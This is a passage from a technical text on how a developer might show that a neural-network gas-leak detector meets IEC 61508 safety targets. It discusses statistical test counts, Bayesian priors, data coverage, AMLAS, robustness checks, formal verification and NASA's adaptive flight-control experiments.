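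Such a campaign would reveal little about the valve. The main danger with a valve is that it sticks unnoticed between inspections, which is unlikely if technicians operate it ten times a day. The developer can instead calculate the valve's PFD from its failure rate and test interval. Testing the network separately against its own share, 0.001, takes 2,995 failure-free tests.

If the developer wants to allow for one failure, the condition includes the probability of exactly one failure as well as none:

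(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

Allowing one failure raises the number of tests needed for p = 0.002 from 1,497 to about 2,370. The developer has to choose between these plans in advance. If the developer plans to stop at 1,497 tests but continues to 2,370 after seeing one failure, a pathway whose failure probability is exactly 0.002 gets two chances to pass, and its total chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

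The pathway also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. With a true PFD of 0.001, half the limit, it would pass all 1,497 tests only 22% of the time, compared with 74% for a true PFD of 0.0002.

In classical statistics, 95% confidence means that a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the tests, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). It does not mean that the pathway has a 95% chance of being good enough. That chance also depends on how plausible a good pathway was before the tests.

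IEC 61508 has its own table of test numbers in Annex D of Part 7, which gives guidance for software with an operating history. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, call the annex sparse and sometimes misleading. Their own table uses the same mathematics but the opposite end of each SIL band. For SIL 2 at 95% confidence, they list 300 failure-free demands, enough to show a PFD below 0.01, while the annex lists 3,000, enough to show a PFD below 0.001. The gas plant's PFD limit lies between 0.001 and 0.01, so it needs neither figure.

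### Matching the tests to real use

The formula treats the demands as a *Bernoulli process*, a series of independent trials with the same probability of failure each time, like tosses of a biased coin. If a safety case uses the formula, Ladkin and Littlewood want it to document why the demands fit this model, why testers would have noticed every failure, and why past inputs represent future ones.

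The last of these conditions concerns the *operational profile*, the probability distribution of the inputs that a system will receive in use. The developer has to draw the tests from this distribution, and Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the match must be exact. They give the example of software with a hidden maintenance mode, which a particular combination of inputs activates. The supplier's records contain no such input, because nobody used that mode in normal operation. If the combination occurs now and then in a new application, the software will fail each time, even though the old and new distributions differ at only one point.

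For the gas plant, the profile has to include the weather. In the earlier fog example, 5% of leaks happen in fog and the network misses 2% of those, which makes its overall miss rate too high. If 2,995 leaks were staged in the right proportions, about 150 would be in fog, and the network would probably miss about three of them. Its chance of passing the whole campaign would be about 1%. If the team tested only in clear air, the same network would have a 22% chance of passing, because it misses only 0.05% of leaks in those conditions.

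Some differences between tests and use are harder to notice. In another of Ladkin and Littlewood's examples, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals at all. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. Similarly, the technician standing beside the pipe in every staged leak could be influencing the gas plant's network without anyone noticing.

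Independence is a reasonable assumption for real leaks, which are years apart. *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2022) defends it for this reason for nuclear reactor shutdown systems. The assumption is less reasonable for staged leaks, because ten releases on one morning share the same light, wind and dirt on the lens. In the extreme case where all ten releases on a day always gave the same result, a 150-day campaign would contain only 150 independent tests. These would show only that the PFD is below about 0.02, which is ten times the limit.

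Published papers do not entirely agree on the effect of assuming independence. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, believe it is negligible when failures are absent or rare, but say that this needs further study. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that the assumption is conservative for a small number of tests but increasingly optimistic after a large number. Since the gas plant needs thousands of tests, its developer should spread them over many days and seasons.

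Someone also has to judge each result correctly. This is fairly easy in a staged test, because the team knows when it released gas. It is harder in ordinary operation, where a leak that the network misses may disperse unnoticed, leaving no record of the leak or the network's failure.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) finds that incomplete records can lead an assessor to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even if the assessor tries to use them conservatively. Its example is a monitor in an automated vehicle that either allows a planned movement or intervenes. The monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two unnecessary interventions and two failures to intervene. A less detailed log might record only the total of four errors.

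They also describe the difficulty of judging whether an intervention was necessary. If the vehicle brakes and no accident follows, that does not show that it needed to brake. An assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, and the answer depends on the model used. In the gas plant, closing the valve stops the flow, so technicians who arrive and find no gas may not know whether the trip was spurious or the network detected a small leak.

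The result also applies only to the version the developer tested. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) makes this a condition for using test data to support a reliability claim. If the developer retrains the network after a miss, they normally have to restart the count, because the new weights may introduce other errors. Changes after installation raise the same problem.

### The limits of testing before installation

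For equipment that operates continuously, the developer counts hours rather than demands. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of none in T hours is e^(−λT), so 95% confidence requires:

T ≥ −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3/λ

The developer needs about 30 million failure-free hours to show a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour. One device would take about 3,400 years to accumulate those hours, and 1,000 copies would take about 3.4 years. At the strictest limit in IEC 61508, 10⁻⁹ per hour, even 1,000 copies would need about 340 years.

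Two papers from 1993 established this limit as a general problem for software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, conclude that standard estimation methods require an impractical amount of testing for life-critical software. Models that extrapolate from the decline in failures as developers fix bugs do not avoid this testing. Butler and Finelli also reject avoiding it by assuming that several separately written versions fail independently, because they consider that assumption unjustifiable. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, observe that critical software often requires dependability near or beyond the limit of the state of the art.

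For automated vehicles, Zhao and colleagues give a likely safety target of 10⁻¹⁰ fatal events per mile. By the formula, a developer would need 30 billion miles without a fatality to show that the target is met. When they wrote in 2020, Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads, less than a thousandth of that distance. It had also driven more than 10 billion simulated miles, but those miles count as evidence only to the extent that the simulation can be trusted.

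Despite this limit, statistical testing can still work for some safety functions. The main computerised protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, needed a PFD no higher than 0.001 because the plant had other protection, including a hard-wired backup. Littlewood and Strigini report in their 2022 letter that statistical testing eventually demonstrated this with high confidence. The gas plant's network has the same PFD requirement, but staging gas leaks in fog is harder than generating inputs for a reactor protection system.

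Work on railways has produced a less demanding target. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, report that the German research project safe.trAIn considers a PFD of 1% appropriate for such systems. This is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, and 299 failure-free demands would support it. Earlier analyses they cite derived objectives ranging from SIL 1 to, in exceptional cases, SIL 3. Thomas and Conrad expect that a learned component on its own may reach only a basic level of integrity, or perhaps an initial SIL, and that most safety-critical applications will need further protection around it.

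For learned components, Morikawa and Matsubara list both direct measurement of the dangerous failure rate and *proven in use* evidence, which comes from past operation. Braband and Schäbe doubt that developers can collect enough proven-in-use evidence. They cite requirements of 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4, and say that experience shows so many hours are hard to accumulate. By the formula, their SIL 1 figure corresponds to the strict end of its band and their SIL 4 figure to the lenient end, so the real difference between the levels is larger than the difference between these figures.

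### The dispute over statistical evidence

Many engineers reject the idea that software has a failure rate at all. Nick Tudor, whose company works on software verification, did so in March 2015 on the System Safety mailing list, in the thread *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*. He agreed that the environment is random but said that software is not, and therefore has no "reliability" (Tudor, 2015). Bev Littlewood, a professor who had published on software reliability since 1973, replied that the main source of uncertainty is the software's interaction with the world (Littlewood, 2015). They hardly disagreed about the facts, and the gas plant's developer needs to know the miss rate whether or not it is called reliability.

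Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that the assumption of a constant failure probability is usually unwarranted. In one of their examples, a program adds one to a counter on each run. It works perfectly 65,535 times, then fails because the counter returns to zero. In another, a program cannot handle 29 February. If an engineer starts it on 1 March 2016, it will run for about 35,000 hours without a failure and then stop working on 29 February 2020.

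Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, answers that these examples break the conditions for using a Bernoulli process. Littlewood and Strigini largely agree, calling it "a textbook mistake" to test a program that depends on the date without sampling the dates on which it will run. They say this mistake is no reason to give up statistical reasoning.

The defenders also apply the conditions strictly to arguments from their own side. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who wants to use an operating system in a SIL 3 function because it has run for 100 million hours without a relevant failure. They reject the argument because everything the system receives between starting up and shutting down counts as one input, and the same input will hardly ever occur twice. They consider it implausible that anyone could show that future use would have the same distribution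 of inputs as past use.

The counter example is less of a problem for the gas plant than for most software. A fixed-weight network of the kind described here keeps no memory of earlier pictures. The controller does keep a short memory, because it waits for three "leak" results in a row. Ladkin and Littlewood deal with this by treating the whole series of inputs as a single input, provided that the software returns to a known starting state before the next series. In the gas plant, the series of pictures from one leak would therefore count as one demand.

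The leap-day example is more worrying because a test campaign from March to August would never expose the camera to low winter sun, and five months of perfect results would not reveal any problem this causes. Daniels and Tudor also point out that a million copies running for an hour each do not give the same evidence as one copy running for a million hours. For the gas plant's network, the variety of conditions matters more than the length of any one run, but observing a thousand plants during the same summer would provide no evidence about winter.

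Daniels and Tudor also argue that defects cluster, so a failure in one part of a program makes others nearby more likely. Clustering does not by itself invalidate the formula. Even if all the network's errors occur in fog, the probability of failure is constant as long as each test has the same chance of taking place in fog as a real leak. But because errors may cluster, a developer who sees one miss should look for its cause rather than simply extend the test campaign.

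Standards differ on estimating software failure rates. IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing, and highly recommends it for validation at SIL 4. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, warns against treating its software levels as failure rates. Daniels and Tudor also cite its statement that available reliability methods do not give trustworthy results. However, the passage they quote is about predictions from development data, such as code structure or the rate at which testers find defects, so it is weak evidence against counting failures in realistic tests.

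Daniels and Tudor recommend the development practices in DO-178C instead of statistics, citing nearly 30 years of good service experience. Littlewood and Strigini agree that the record is extraordinarily impressive, but reply that an argument from 30 years of experience is itself statistical, only less explicit. They add that finding aircraft software extremely reliable after massive use is different from claiming high confidence in its reliability before it enters service.

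Relying on the usual development practices instead of statistics is also weaker for a neural network than for aircraft software, because those practices do not show that trained weights are correct. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) adds that quantifying software reliability helps to show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, and that a developer who merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce them. He thinks quantification is possible in some cases but unlikely to be practical in all.

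Even so, Ladkin and Littlewood say that statistical evaluation alone is rarely enough, and that assessors usually also need to know about the software's design and requirements. They know of very few cases in which anyone has adequately demonstrated to assessors that software meets the failure rate its SIL implies, although they think this should be routine.

### Combining tests with prior knowledge

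Bayesian statistics lets the developer include other evidence. An assessor starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible values of the PFD, and uses the test results to update it to a *posterior*. The assessor can then state the probability that the PFD is below 0.002, which classical confidence does not provide.

The difficulty is choosing the prior. When tests produce few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior's exact shape, and nobody can justify a complete curve. An assessor who picks a mathematically convenient one adds assumptions without evidence, and these can make the result dangerously optimistic. *Conservative Bayesian inference* avoids this by using only the parts of the prior that the assessor can defend. In Zhao and colleagues' study of automated vehicles, these are three numbers:

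- ε, the failure rate that the developers aimed for;
- θ, the assessor's confidence before the tests that they achieved it;
- a lower limit on the failure rate, since no real system is perfect.

Infinitely many priors fit these numbers. The method finds the one that gives the lowest posterior confidence in the claim, so any other prior that fits would give at least as much. Zhao and colleagues prove that this worst prior has only two possible values. When there are no failures, one value is ε, the worst rate that still meets the developers' aim. The other is just above the claimed limit p, where a bad system is hardest to expose. The lowest confidence that the PFD is within the limit is then:

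θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose the developer aimed for a PFD of 0.0005 and wants 95% confidence that it is no higher than 0.002. The number of failure-free tests depends on the assessor's starting confidence:

| Prior confidence that the PFD is at most 0.0005 | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1,961 |
| 70% | 1,397 |
| 90% | 498 |
| 95% | 0 |

The classical calculation required 1,497 tests. An assessor with weak prior confidence needs more than that, and one with strong prior confidence needs far fewer. An assessor with 95% prior confidence already believes the claim before any tests, so the whole argument depends on the evidence for that belief. The method based on prior confidence also cannot support a claim as strict as the developers' original aim, however many tests the system passes.

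If the lower limit on the PFD is 1 in 100,000 and the prior confidence is 90%, a single failure raises the number of tests from 498 to about 3,040, more than in the classical calculation. The worst prior now places the good systems at the lower limit, where a failure is very unlikely, so the observed failure is strong evidence against them.

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on experience. An assessor could take the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to have no safety faults after extensive use, and then reduce it to allow for doubtful data. Failure-free simulation could raise the figure. This method is hard to apply to neural networks because they have little comparable history in safety functions. Zhao, Banks and colleagues instead propose a framework that takes a starting figure from robustness verification, together with the assessor's confidence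 in the verification. They say that justifying this confidence rigorously is an open challenge, and they expect expert judgement to be unavoidable.

The framework also connects the PFD to the *generalisation error*, a quantity that machine-learning researchers already use. It is the total probability, under the operational profile, of all inputs that the network classifies wrongly. Part of it may be irreducible, because training cannot help if a picture contains too little information to tell steam from gas. In the framework, a demand is typically one picture, whereas in the gas plant it is the whole series of pictures from a leak.

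A prior that is conservative for one measure can be optimistic for another. In the example with 90% prior confidence, the worst prior for the claim about 0.002 places the bad systems just above that value. With this prior, the average PFD before testing would be 0.00065. But the assessor's knowledge also allows for a 10% chance that the pathway fails every time, which would make the average at least 0.1. Zhao and colleagues therefore find the worst-case prior separately for each measure.

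*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* concludes that fairly high prior confidence could reduce the testing of an automated vehicle enough to make it feasible. Salako and Muhammad describe a further development, in which the owner starts with limited use and expands it as evidence of safe operation accumulates. This approach suits vehicles that travel millions of miles, but it would help the gas plant very little, since one leak in ten years produces almost no evidence.

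### Estimating the failure rate from many small regions

Counting test failures makes no use of how the network behaves on pictures close to the ones in the test. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, include this information in a method that they call a reliability assessment model. It estimates the probability that the network misclassifies the next input, in four steps:

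1. Divide the space of possible inputs into small cells. Each cell has to be smaller than the shortest distance between two examples with different correct labels, so that the same label should be correct throughout the cell.
2. Estimate the probability Opᵢ that the next input will fall in cell i. This is the operational profile, which the method derives from the density of the collected data.
3. Generate random inputs inside each cell and measure the fraction λᵢ that the network gets wrong.
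4. Combine the results, giving more weight to the cells that the network will encounter more often:

λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ

The method also carries the uncertainty of the individual estimates through to an upper bound on λ. Dong and colleagues first tried it on points in a square, a problem that the company Siemens Mobility had set as a challenge. They divided the square into 62,500 cells. They then repeated the exercise with two other artificial data sets, one sparse and one dense:

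| Data set | Error on test data | Average error over all cells | Estimate weighted by use | 97.5% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 0.0180 | 0.0030 | 0.0049 | 0.0049 |
| Sparse data | 0.0800 | 0.0080 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| Dense data | 0.0079 | 0.0047 | 0.0052 | 0.0053 |

The weighting matters most in the Siemens example, where the network made most of its errors near the middle of the square. Inputs were also most common there, so the weighted estimate is higher than the simple average.

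The comparison with the test error is less reassuring. If the test points follow the operational profile, as the method's data are assumed to, the test error estimates the same probability. Yet for the sparse data it is almost ten times the upper bound. This is probably because, in a cell that contains no data, the method takes as correct the answer that wins a vote among the network's own answers for random inputs in that cell. If the network is wrong throughout the cell, the wrong answer wins the vote and the method records almost no error, which the narrow bounds do not account for.

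A picture has too many pixels for anyone to divide the whole input space into cells. Dong and colleagues therefore use a second network to compress each picture into a few numbers, 8 for handwritten digits and 16 for small colour photographs, and estimate the operational profile in that smaller space. They then measure the error in a random sample of regions around real pictures. For networks with ordinary training, the average error in these regions was higher than the error on the test data, so a normal test had not detected some of the networks' sensitivity to small changes.

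They also applied the method to two vehicles. The first was a simulated underwater robot that had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, a gas canister and its docking cage. *Adversarial training*, in which developers include pictures slightly altered to cause errors, improved the network's estimated reliability. The second was a real ground vehicle that had to recognise five traffic signs. Here adversarial training reduced the network's average precision, a standard score for object detection, from 0.98 to about 0.81. The results showed that it could make the network less reliable overall, so a developer who measured only resistance to small changes in the pictures could have chosen the worse network.

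The vehicle studies compare training methods and do not check the estimates against failures in later service. Dong and colleagues state the method's seven assumptions and list several unsolved problems, including how to learn the operational profile from sparse data and how to label new inputs correctly.

These problems would be serious in the gas plant. If the data contained no leaks in fog, the estimated profile would give such leaks almost no weight. If the network classified every leak in fog as "no leak", a vote among its own answers would count all those answers as correct. Dong and colleagues suggest asking people to label inputs where the network may be failing badly, but the gas plant's developer would first have to know that fog might be one of those conditions. The method also estimates errors per picture, not per leak. Staged leaks in all the plant's weather conditions would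 be better evidence for the claim of one missed leak in 1,000, and the cell estimates could help decide which conditions need the most tests.

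## Evidence from how the network was specified, trained and verified

Test counts can show how often the gas plant's network misses leaks, but not why. IEC 61508 also controls design mistakes through disciplined development. Part 3 lists techniques for each step, from writing the software requirements to final validation. Many of these techniques still work for a neural network, but others rely on developers specifying what the software should do and then writing code that does it.

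### Which requirements of Part 3 still apply

For the gas plant, the answers in the annex to ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reprinted, come to roughly this:

| Technique in Part 3 | Code and libraries that run the network | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing requirements to the design | Works as usual | Possible for data and tests, but not for particular weights |
| Coding standards and code review | Work as usual | Very difficult to apply |
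| Running every statement and branch in tests | Works as usual | Easy to achieve, but uninformative |
| Limits on size and complexity | Apply to modules and their interfaces | Apply to nodes, connections and layers |
| Functional and statistical testing | Works as usual | Works as usual |
| Analysing and retesting changes | Works as usual | Works, but retraining can change any result |

In the pressure-valve example, one comparison in the code implements the limit of 2.6 bar. The gas plant's network has no single weight that implements "detect leaks in fog", because each weight can affect the results for many different pictures. TR 5469 lists most forms of tracing as applicable to AI, but also explains that the training data replace the individual specification statements that engineers would normally trace. Both statements can hold if tracing stops at the data. The developer can link the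 fog requirement to the fog pictures and tests, but not to the part of the network that fulfils it.

Full code coverage doesn't show that a neural network has been tested thoroughly. In conventional software, a branch is a point where the program does one of two things, and a coverage figure below 100% can reveal that the tests never took one of them. A typical neural network has no such branches. It performs the same arithmetic on every picture, so a single picture can run all of its code, and coverage will be 100% even if the tests contain no fog. Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) came to a similar conclusion in *Safely Entering the Deep* about ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard derived from IEC 61508. They found that neither source code review nor exhaustive coverage testing is applicable to deep networks, which can have hundreds of millions of weights.

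Engineers also can no longer check safety measures one at a time. In conventional software, they usually design these measures not to interfere with each other, but in a neural network all the measures share the same weights. If the developer adds pictures of steam to reduce spurious trips, retraining may make the network miss pale gas clouds. The developer therefore has to repeat the leak tests as well as the steam tests.

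The hardware and tools need their own evidence. TR 5469 cites research that found deep networks fairly insensitive to random bit errors, and suggests deliberately changing individual weights to find the vulnerable parts. Zhang and Li (2019), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, found only seven studies of how the special chips that run networks cope with errors, and those covered only specific types of error. The IET guide recommends configuration control, which means recording exactly which versions of the code, data and third-party libraries are in use.

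Zhang and Li sorted 83 studies from 2011 to 2018 by which aims of IEC 61508-3 they served. For software architecture, 31 studies dealt with simplicity and understandability, ten with freedom from design faults, only one with correctness against the safety requirements, and none with completeness against them. The counts are old, and they measure researchers' attention rather than their success. The lack of work on correctness and completeness is unsurprising, because both are hard to study without a full specification.

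### The three-stage realization principle

TR 5469 uses the *three-stage realization principle* to organise the evidence for such networks around the flow of data. The principle is a way of looking at an AI system and does not replace the safety lifecycle.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | Camera pictures and records of gas releases | Labelled data for training and testing |
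| Knowledge induction | The training data, plus human knowledge of leaks and of machine learning | A network with fixed weights |
| Processing and generation of outputs | A new picture and the fixed weights | "Leak" or "no leak" |

For each stage, the developer chooses desirable properties, divides them into topics, selects methods for each topic and sets criteria for accepting the results. The developer then has to show, in an overall argument, that the criteria are consistent with the risk target.

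Suppose the property is that the network works in bad weather, the topic is leaks in fog, and the method is to stage releases in fog. In the earlier illustrative example, 5% of leaks happen in fog, and the network misses 0.0005 of leaks in clear air. If it is to stay within its share of 0.001, the fraction m of foggy leaks that it may miss is:

0.95 × 0.0005 + 0.05 × m ≤ 0.001

m ≤ 0.0105

The acceptance criterion would therefore be a miss rate of at most about 1% in fog. The network in that example missed 2% of leaks in fog, so it would fail.

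TR 5469 works through two examples, a road vehicle that detects pedestrians and a warehouse robot that makes a protective stop. In the vehicle example, two people independently label every image, and a third relabels a random 10% of them. This should catch most careless mistakes, but it would not catch an error that all three people make, such as mistaking a wisp of gas for steam.

The examples do not include a risk calculation. The robot's criteria include performance indicators for single pixels, whole images and sequences, but no thresholds for them. TR 5469 still places both networks in class II because methods are available for each property. This classification shows only that a developer would have methods to apply. The developer also needs a calculation like the one for fog to find out whether the results are good enough for a particular plant.

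### Data requirements and coverage

The hazard analysis determines what the data must contain. TR 5469 gives four criteria, which for the gas plant would be:

- The data include every hazardous scenario that the analysis identified, such as a leak from a corroded flange.
- The test data for each scenario cover all reasonable variations, such as wind, darkness and a partly hidden plume.
- There are enough examples of each variation, and they differ enough from each other.
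- The network's results stay the same when a picture changes in ways that should not matter.

Combining even a few factors produces many variations for the data to cover. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, present AMLAS, a University of York method for assuring machine-learning components. Their main example is a network that detects stop signs for an automated car. They describe its surroundings with four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. This gives 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations, and they require the data to include samples of every viable one.

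TR 5469 also describes a less demanding approach, *pair-wise coverage*, for moderately strict safety requirements. It requires the data to include every pair of levels from different features, such as heavy rain with a damaged sign. The stop-sign example has 183 such pairs. Each picture contains 15 of them, so about 20 well-chosen pictures could include them all, although a real data set would need many pictures of each pair. Pair-wise data may miss a failure that three conditions cause together but no two of them cause. For the gas plant, the data could include fog at night, a hidden plume at night and a hidden plume in fog, but no hidden plume on a foggy night. For stricter requirements, the developer can demand every combination of three.

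Besides completeness, Paterson and colleagues ask whether the data are relevant, accurate and balanced. In their example, the car will drive on British roads but the pictures come from Germany, so the developers have to remove signs that don't exist in Britain. The data also contain too little heavy rain, so the developers add synthetic pictures of it. The gas plant's developer might likewise add simulated plumes, but would need evidence that they resemble real gas as this camera records it. Otherwise the network may learn to recognise the simulator's plumes rather than real ones.

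Good coverage shows that the network had an opportunity to learn each known condition and that the tests could have exposed a failure under that condition. It does not show that the network learned to handle any of them, and it cannot reveal a condition that the hazard analysis left out.

### Training records and independent test data

A training log records each design decision and the reason for it, including the type of network, the settings and the versions the developers rejected. The log can also show that they used recognised techniques against *overfitting*, where a network learns peculiarities of its training pictures that don't apply elsewhere. One technique, *regularisation*, penalises large weights during training. Another, *dropout*, switches off random parts of the network during training so that it cannot depend on any single node.

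These records support the claim that the developers worked carefully, which is part of reducing the risk as far as practicable. However, they do not establish an upper limit on the number of leaks that the network will miss.

Training also creates a problem for the test results. Developers usually train many versions and keep the best one, whose score may be partly luck. Suppose 20 versions are all exactly at the permitted miss rate and each has a 5% chance of passing a test. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is:

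1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The risk of accepting an inadequate network has risen from 5% to 64%. AMLAS therefore requires two separate sets of test data. The developers use *internal test data* to choose among their versions. People independent of the developers collect and manage the *verification data*, and apply them only to a version the developers consider fit for release. If that version fails and the developers use the results to improve the next one, the verification data gradually lose their independence too.

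For the gas plant, the developer also has to keep all pictures of the same leak in either the training data or the verification data. If pictures of a staged leak from the same minute are split between the two, the network is verified on pictures almost identical to ones it was trained on.

Paterson and colleagues want the verification data to contain a higher proportion of difficult cases than normal operation would. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it raises the overall failure rate measured in testing. In the fog example, if half of the gas plant's test leaks were in fog, the network would miss about 1% of all the test leaks, compared with about 0.15% of leaks in service. The developer therefore has to report the failure rate for each condition separately and weight the rates by how often each condition occurs in service.

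### Robustness testing

Robustness tests slightly alter the camera's pictures, which the previous techniques leave unchanged, and check whether the network's result changes. In *metamorphic testing*, the developer makes a change whose effect on the correct answer is known. For example, if the developer shifts a picture of a leak by a few pixels or darkens it a little, the network should still answer "leak". The developer can therefore make many tests from one labelled picture.

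For stricter safety requirements, TR 5469 suggests estimating the *maximum safe radius*, the largest change to a picture that cannot alter the network's result. It also lists *adversarial training*, which made Dong and colleagues' road-sign network more robust but less precise.

A failed robustness test is useful because it gives the developer a specific picture to investigate, but a pass is weaker evidence. Zhang and Li point out that a network that resists adversarial changes, which are small alterations designed to cause errors, is not necessarily free from design faults. It may still fail when the sensor signal deteriorates in an ordinary way. The gas plant's network could correctly classify every slightly altered picture of a leak and still miss a leak from an unfamiliar kind of pipe.

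### Formal verification

A robustness test tries only some altered pictures, whereas *formal verification* is an attempt to prove a property for all of them at once. That property is usually the robustness condition, that no change within a permitted limit alters the network's result for a given picture.

One way to attempt a proof is to calculate the range of values each node can take, using the ranges from the previous layer. If the final score's entire range is above the alarm threshold, no permitted change can turn "leak" into "no leak".

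The ranges can be too wide. Suppose two nodes both output the brightness of the same pixel, which may vary from 0.4 to 0.6, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but a method that treats the nodes separately gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. Such a method may fail to prove something that is true. More exact methods track how the nodes depend on each other, but they take much longer. Zhang and Li describe this conflict between efficiency and accuracy, and report one approach that could handle only three layers and 64 inputs. By comparison, a 512 by 512 picture has more than 262,000 pixels.

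Later methods can verify larger networks, but in 2025 Paterson and colleagues wrote that the techniques did not yet scale to the networks in many industrial applications. The gas plant's developer may be able to avoid this problem by choosing a small network, since the camera always shows the same pipework. However, a smaller network might miss more leaks, which no proof would make up for.

Even a complete proof covers only the property that the engineers wrote down. A proof about small changes to 3,000 pictures does not apply to a leak that looks unlike all of them. Like a robustness test, it also does not show that the network's results on the original pictures were correct.

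Developers can choose a more meaningful measure of change than a general distance between pictures. Paterson and colleagues use a tool called DeepCert to add increasing amounts of simulated fog to images. In their illustrative chart, the stop-sign detector meets its requirement up to a fog level of 0.5. The developer can then argue that the detector is robust enough if fog in normal operation stays below that level. This argument needs measurements of real fog, because the proof covers a mathematical model of fog. For the gas plant, the model would also have to represent how fog hides the edge of a plume.

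### Explanation methods

An explanation method is meant to show what led to a particular result. A common form is a *heat map*, which marks the parts of a picture that most influenced the result. If the gas plant's network had learned to respond to the technician in the staged leaks, a heat map could highlight the technician instead of the gas, revealing a serious fault despite a high test score.

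Explanations of individual results can help to find faults, as the technician example shows. Zhang and Li dismiss them as "not meaningful for safety assurance", which is fair only if the purpose is to prove that there are no faults. A heat map that highlights the plume applies to only one picture and does not show how the network used the highlighted part. TR 5469 adds that explaining a network's middle layers is not enough to justify safe behaviour, because unexplained processing in other layers can invalidate the explanation.

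Zhang and Li prefer methods that reveal the internal logic of the whole network, for example by converting it into a *decision tree*, a series of simple questions that leads to an answer. They found few such methods, and most worked only on small or specific networks. If the gas plant's developer could extract the complete logic, engineers could rewrite it as ordinary software and apply Part 3 as usual.

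### How AMLAS arranges the evidence

AMLAS arranges this evidence in six stages, starting from the hazards of the whole system. If a stage gives a poor result, the developers may have to return to an earlier one.

| Stage | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Detect a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres |
| 2. Machine-learning requirements | Reach a score of at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare |
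| 3. Data | Collect relevant, complete, accurate and balanced pictures |
| 4. Training | Record the design choices and select a version with internal test data |
| 5. Verification | Apply independent data and test how much fog the network can cope with |
| 6. Deployment | Repeat the tests on the car's own computer and monitor the network in use |

The first stage turns a hazard into a requirement. Paterson and colleagues begin with how many missed signs would be acceptable per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. They then consider how many signs the car passes, how many frames it captures of each one and how far away it must start to brake. A second requirement limits false detections to less than 1% of frames, because a false detection could make the car brake suddenly and be hit from behind.

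These requirements depend heavily on the software that receives the detections. At 30 miles an hour, the car covers the last 80 metres in about six seconds. At an illustrative rate of 30 frames a second, its camera takes about 180 frames in that time. Missing the sign in nine of them (5%) would do no harm if the misses were spread out. But a detector that missed one sign in 20 completely, and detected the others in every frame, would also be right in 95% of frames. The limit on false detections would permit one about every three seconds, so later processing has to filter them out.

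The second stage has a gap. The developers have to show that a network scoring 0.90 meets all the original safety requirements. The score is *mean average precision*, which combines missed signs, false detections and position errors. Paterson and colleagues propose showing that a position error large enough to violate the score also violates the safety requirement on position. The developers need to show the reverse, because this argument leaves open whether a network could reach the score and still break the safety requirement. The gas plant's developer would do better to test the actual requirement, a timely run of "leak" results in 99.9% of leaks.

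The last stage covers changes made after verification. The car's computer needs a lighter software library, which stores the weights less precisely, so the developers must repeat the verification on the final hardware. A gas plant that ran its network on a small chip inside the camera would have to do the same.

Researchers, including some of the method's developers, have also applied AMLAS to a pedestrian braking system, a decision aid for treating sepsis and a wildfire alert. The wildfire system has the same two hazards as the gas plant's network, missing a real emergency and reporting a false one. These studies suggest that developers can follow the method in different fields, but Paterson and colleagues say it is still an open question how to define precise safety metrics and justify the data requirements. AMLAS shows where a threshold belongs in the argument, but the developer has to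 derive the threshold from the risk analysis.

### NASA's flight experiments

AMLAS is mainly for networks trained before installation. NASA's flight-control experiments involved networks that kept learning during flight, which makes most of the evidence above much harder to use.

The best-documented case is the NF-15B, a modified F-15 fighter that NASA flew with a neural control system in the early 2000s. Ladkin (2024) writes that the system was meant to cope with damaged control surfaces and to let the pilot perform certain manoeuvres better than with standard controls. According to Zhang and Li, NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System used both offline and online training. The weights therefore came partly from training on the ground and partly from adaptation during flight.

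Ladkin also describes an earlier neural network in the MD-11 airliner that NASA flew in 1995 using engine thrust alone. He writes that developers trained it beforehand and it adapted in flight. For the MD-11, he cites only a project description from a NASA image gallery, whereas for the NF-15B he reproduces diagrams from technical papers that show the neural network inside the control system. Ordinary control software can convert a pilot's commands into differences in thrust, so the MD-11 may not have used a neural network at all. The comparison between fixed and adapting networks should therefore rest on the NF-15B.

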